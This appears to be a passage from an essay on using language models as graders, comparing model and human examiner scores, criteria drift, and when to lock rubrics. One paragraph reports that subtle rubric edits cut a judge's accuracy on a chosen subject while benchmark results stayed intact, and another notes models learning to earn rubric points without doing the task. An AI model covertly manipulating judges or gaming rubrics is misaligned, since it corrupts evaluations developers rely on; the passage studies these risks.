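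| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The examiners agreed that the conclusion was right, and every explanation from the three models in the table mentioned the missing section. The dispute was about how much the omission should count. It was as if everyone had given the two police chiefs in the opening example the same scores but weighted the criteria differently.

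Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers an average of at least 5, which is much closer to B's and C's grades than to A's. Three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A, with an average of 2.3, but it gave the first answer 5.5. No model consistently graded as A did, though the models didn't exactly adopt the majority's reading either, since the three in the table placed the first answer one level below B and C. The majority is only two people, and all three disputed answers are to the same question.

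A developer who looked only at agreement scores would miss the dispute. On Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, the three models in the table scored 0.77 and the examiners 0.36. Without the three disputed answers, the models scored 0.79 and the examiners 0.73. The models' apparent advantage in consistency came almost entirely from those three answers, on which they did not split the way the examiners did. Developers often choose the judge that agrees best with the average human score. That method would reject a model that graded like A, even if A's reading of the regulation is legitimate.

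Agreement among models can also reflect shared mistakes. In the experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings on all seven collections that used graded scales. The researchers also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. On 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes, the three other judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), even though they reasoned before each verdict. The rate would have been about 50% if their mistakes had been independent.

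The models may share misleading training data, or the human raters may have followed conventions that nobody wrote into the rubric. In either case, a committee of models can outvote one judge's preference for its own work, but it will repeat a mistake that most of its members make. Combining the three judges' verdicts never significantly improved on the best single judge.

### The case for revising criteria after seeing answers

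The Thai regulation needed a rule about missing citations, but its drafters might not have thought of one until they read an answer that left out the decisive section. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) was the first paper to describe this problem for judge models, and called it "criteria drift". In the study, developers writing criteria to check a language model's output kept changing them as they graded, and reading the output helped them work out what they wanted. Some criteria also depended on the particular model being checked, so replacing that model could make them out of date.

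Shankar and colleagues compare this to how teachers update a marking scheme when they notice a common error, then regrade the earlier papers. Without regrading, a paper's mark would depend on when the teacher graded it.

Developers who train models with rubrics have a further reason to revise those rubrics. Once a model satisfies a criterion every time, that criterion no longer distinguishes its better answers from its worse ones. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues describe systems that write new criteria by comparing the current model's answers with those of a reference model. Other systems add penalties when the model learns to earn points without doing the task well.

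The survey also cites a mathematical argument against fixed criteria. For any finite list, some possible definition of quality is uncorrelated with the resulting score. For example, a rubric that measures only clarity is useless if accuracy is all that matters and the two are unrelated. Adding accuracy to the rubric solves that case, but the longer list will always omit something else that could matter. This is a good argument for using different criteria for different tasks, but not for changing them after seeing a particular answer, because people can often tell from the task alone that accuracy matters.

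### The case for locking them

Criteria that change in response to the answers may improve, or they may come to suit the answers the judge likes. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) examined how experts, ordinary users and language models set criteria before and after seeing output. The output influenced all three. According to the study, experts who started from their own knowledge may then have changed their criteria because they liked or disliked an answer. The study treats this as less of a concern for ordinary users, whose criteria are supposed to reflect what they want.

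The study could not measure how much of the change was real learning and how much was overfitting, or adapting too closely to the examples at hand. Criteria from different sources also became more alike, but that doesn't show they improved, since everyone was responding to the same output. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants could likewise have said that Michael's file had taught them how much education matters to a police chief.

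Someone revising a rubric can also use the changes to manipulate the judge. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, small, natural-looking edits to a rubric reduced a judge's accuracy on a chosen subject by up to 27.9%, while its results on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. If the judge has already been used to train another model, the error can remain in that model after someone corrects the rubric.

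### Practising first, then fixing the criteria

The two arguments are easier to reconcile if the cases that teach people what matters are different from the cases they have to decide. A panel or a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Write a first version of the criteria from the task alone.
2. Have several judges independently apply it to practice cases, such as past applications or answers from earlier models.
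3. Discuss the cases on which they disagree, and add a rule for each gap.
4. Test the revised rubric on practice cases that nobody used to revise it.
5. Lock the rubric, and then open the real cases.

The Thai examiners would have found the gap if they had first graded a practice answer that lacked the decisive section. They could then have agreed, for example, that such an answer earns at most 4, before knowing which candidates this would affect. Akarajaradwong and colleagues left out a practice round to measure how much examiners disagree without one. Thai examiners also normally grade without one.

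A practice round would have made the scores more consistent by getting the examiners to agree on either A's reading or the one B and C shared, but their agreement wouldn't have shown that they chose the right reading. They would still have needed a reason for the choice, preferably one based on what the exam is meant to test.

The fourth step guards against overfitting. If a revised rubric works well on the cases that inspired it but no better than the original on new ones, the revision was probably too specific. After the rubric is locked, practice cases can also serve as examples of high and low scores. Xu and colleagues found that such examples reduced the effect of order, and Rao and Callison-Burch propose testing whether sample essays would bring judges closer to human raters.

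The best evidence for this approach is Shen and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o wrote much better rubrics after reading separate sample answers. They didn't test a rubric that kept changing during the real judgments, so we can't tell whether locking the rubric helped.

Sometimes a real case will still reveal a serious gap in the rubric. As the teachers did, the panel can then write down a new rule and apply it to every candidate, including those already scored. It would be safer still if the person deciding whether to adopt the rule didn't know which finalist it would help.

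### Where detailed rubrics help and where they hurt

Detailed criteria work best when a judge can check each one. In HealthBench, criteria about following instructions produced relatively little self-preference, while criteria about communication produced much more. Li and colleagues similarly found that misleading rubrics and reference answers affected judges less on classification and summarizing than on reasoning, coding, translation and rewriting.

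Graded scales for general qualities are harder to apply. On the learners' essays, none of the three judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's main test matched the human score more than 30% of the time, whereas individual human raters matched the average of the others 51% of the time. The models were mostly too harsh, perhaps because they interpreted level descriptions such as "native-like" more strictly than the raters did. But a different model, Perplexity's Decider, reached 51% with the same descriptions, so accurate scoring is possible with that wording. On one collection of chatbot replies, giving every reply the same scores would have been right 60% of the time, more often than any of the three judges was.

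Chen and colleagues report a benchmark of legal documents that experts had ranked by quality. Rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.91 for direct comparisons between two documents. A lawyer may recognise the better of two arguments without being able to list everything that makes it better, much as Wilson and Schooler's students could judge jam better than they could explain their judgments.

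Pombal and colleagues found that direct comparison produced much more self-preference than rubrics did. A developer comparing legal documents might still do better with direct comparison, as long as the judge did not write either document. A rubric is probably better for checking whether a model followed a list of instructions.

Experts can also choose criteria that sound relevant but predict little. In another study that Chen and colleagues describe, researchers compared rubric scores with whether conversations led to sales. Some criteria predicted sales well and others hardly at all, and including the weak ones made the total score less informative. Judges could have applied every criterion consistently and still missed this problem, because finding it required comparing the scores with sales.

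Rubrics are also better at separating poor answers from acceptable ones than good answers from excellent ones. Answers that meet every requirement receive the same score, or scores that differ only because of small errors in judgment. A hiring panel has the same difficulty with its finalists, who usually got that far by meeting every listed requirement.
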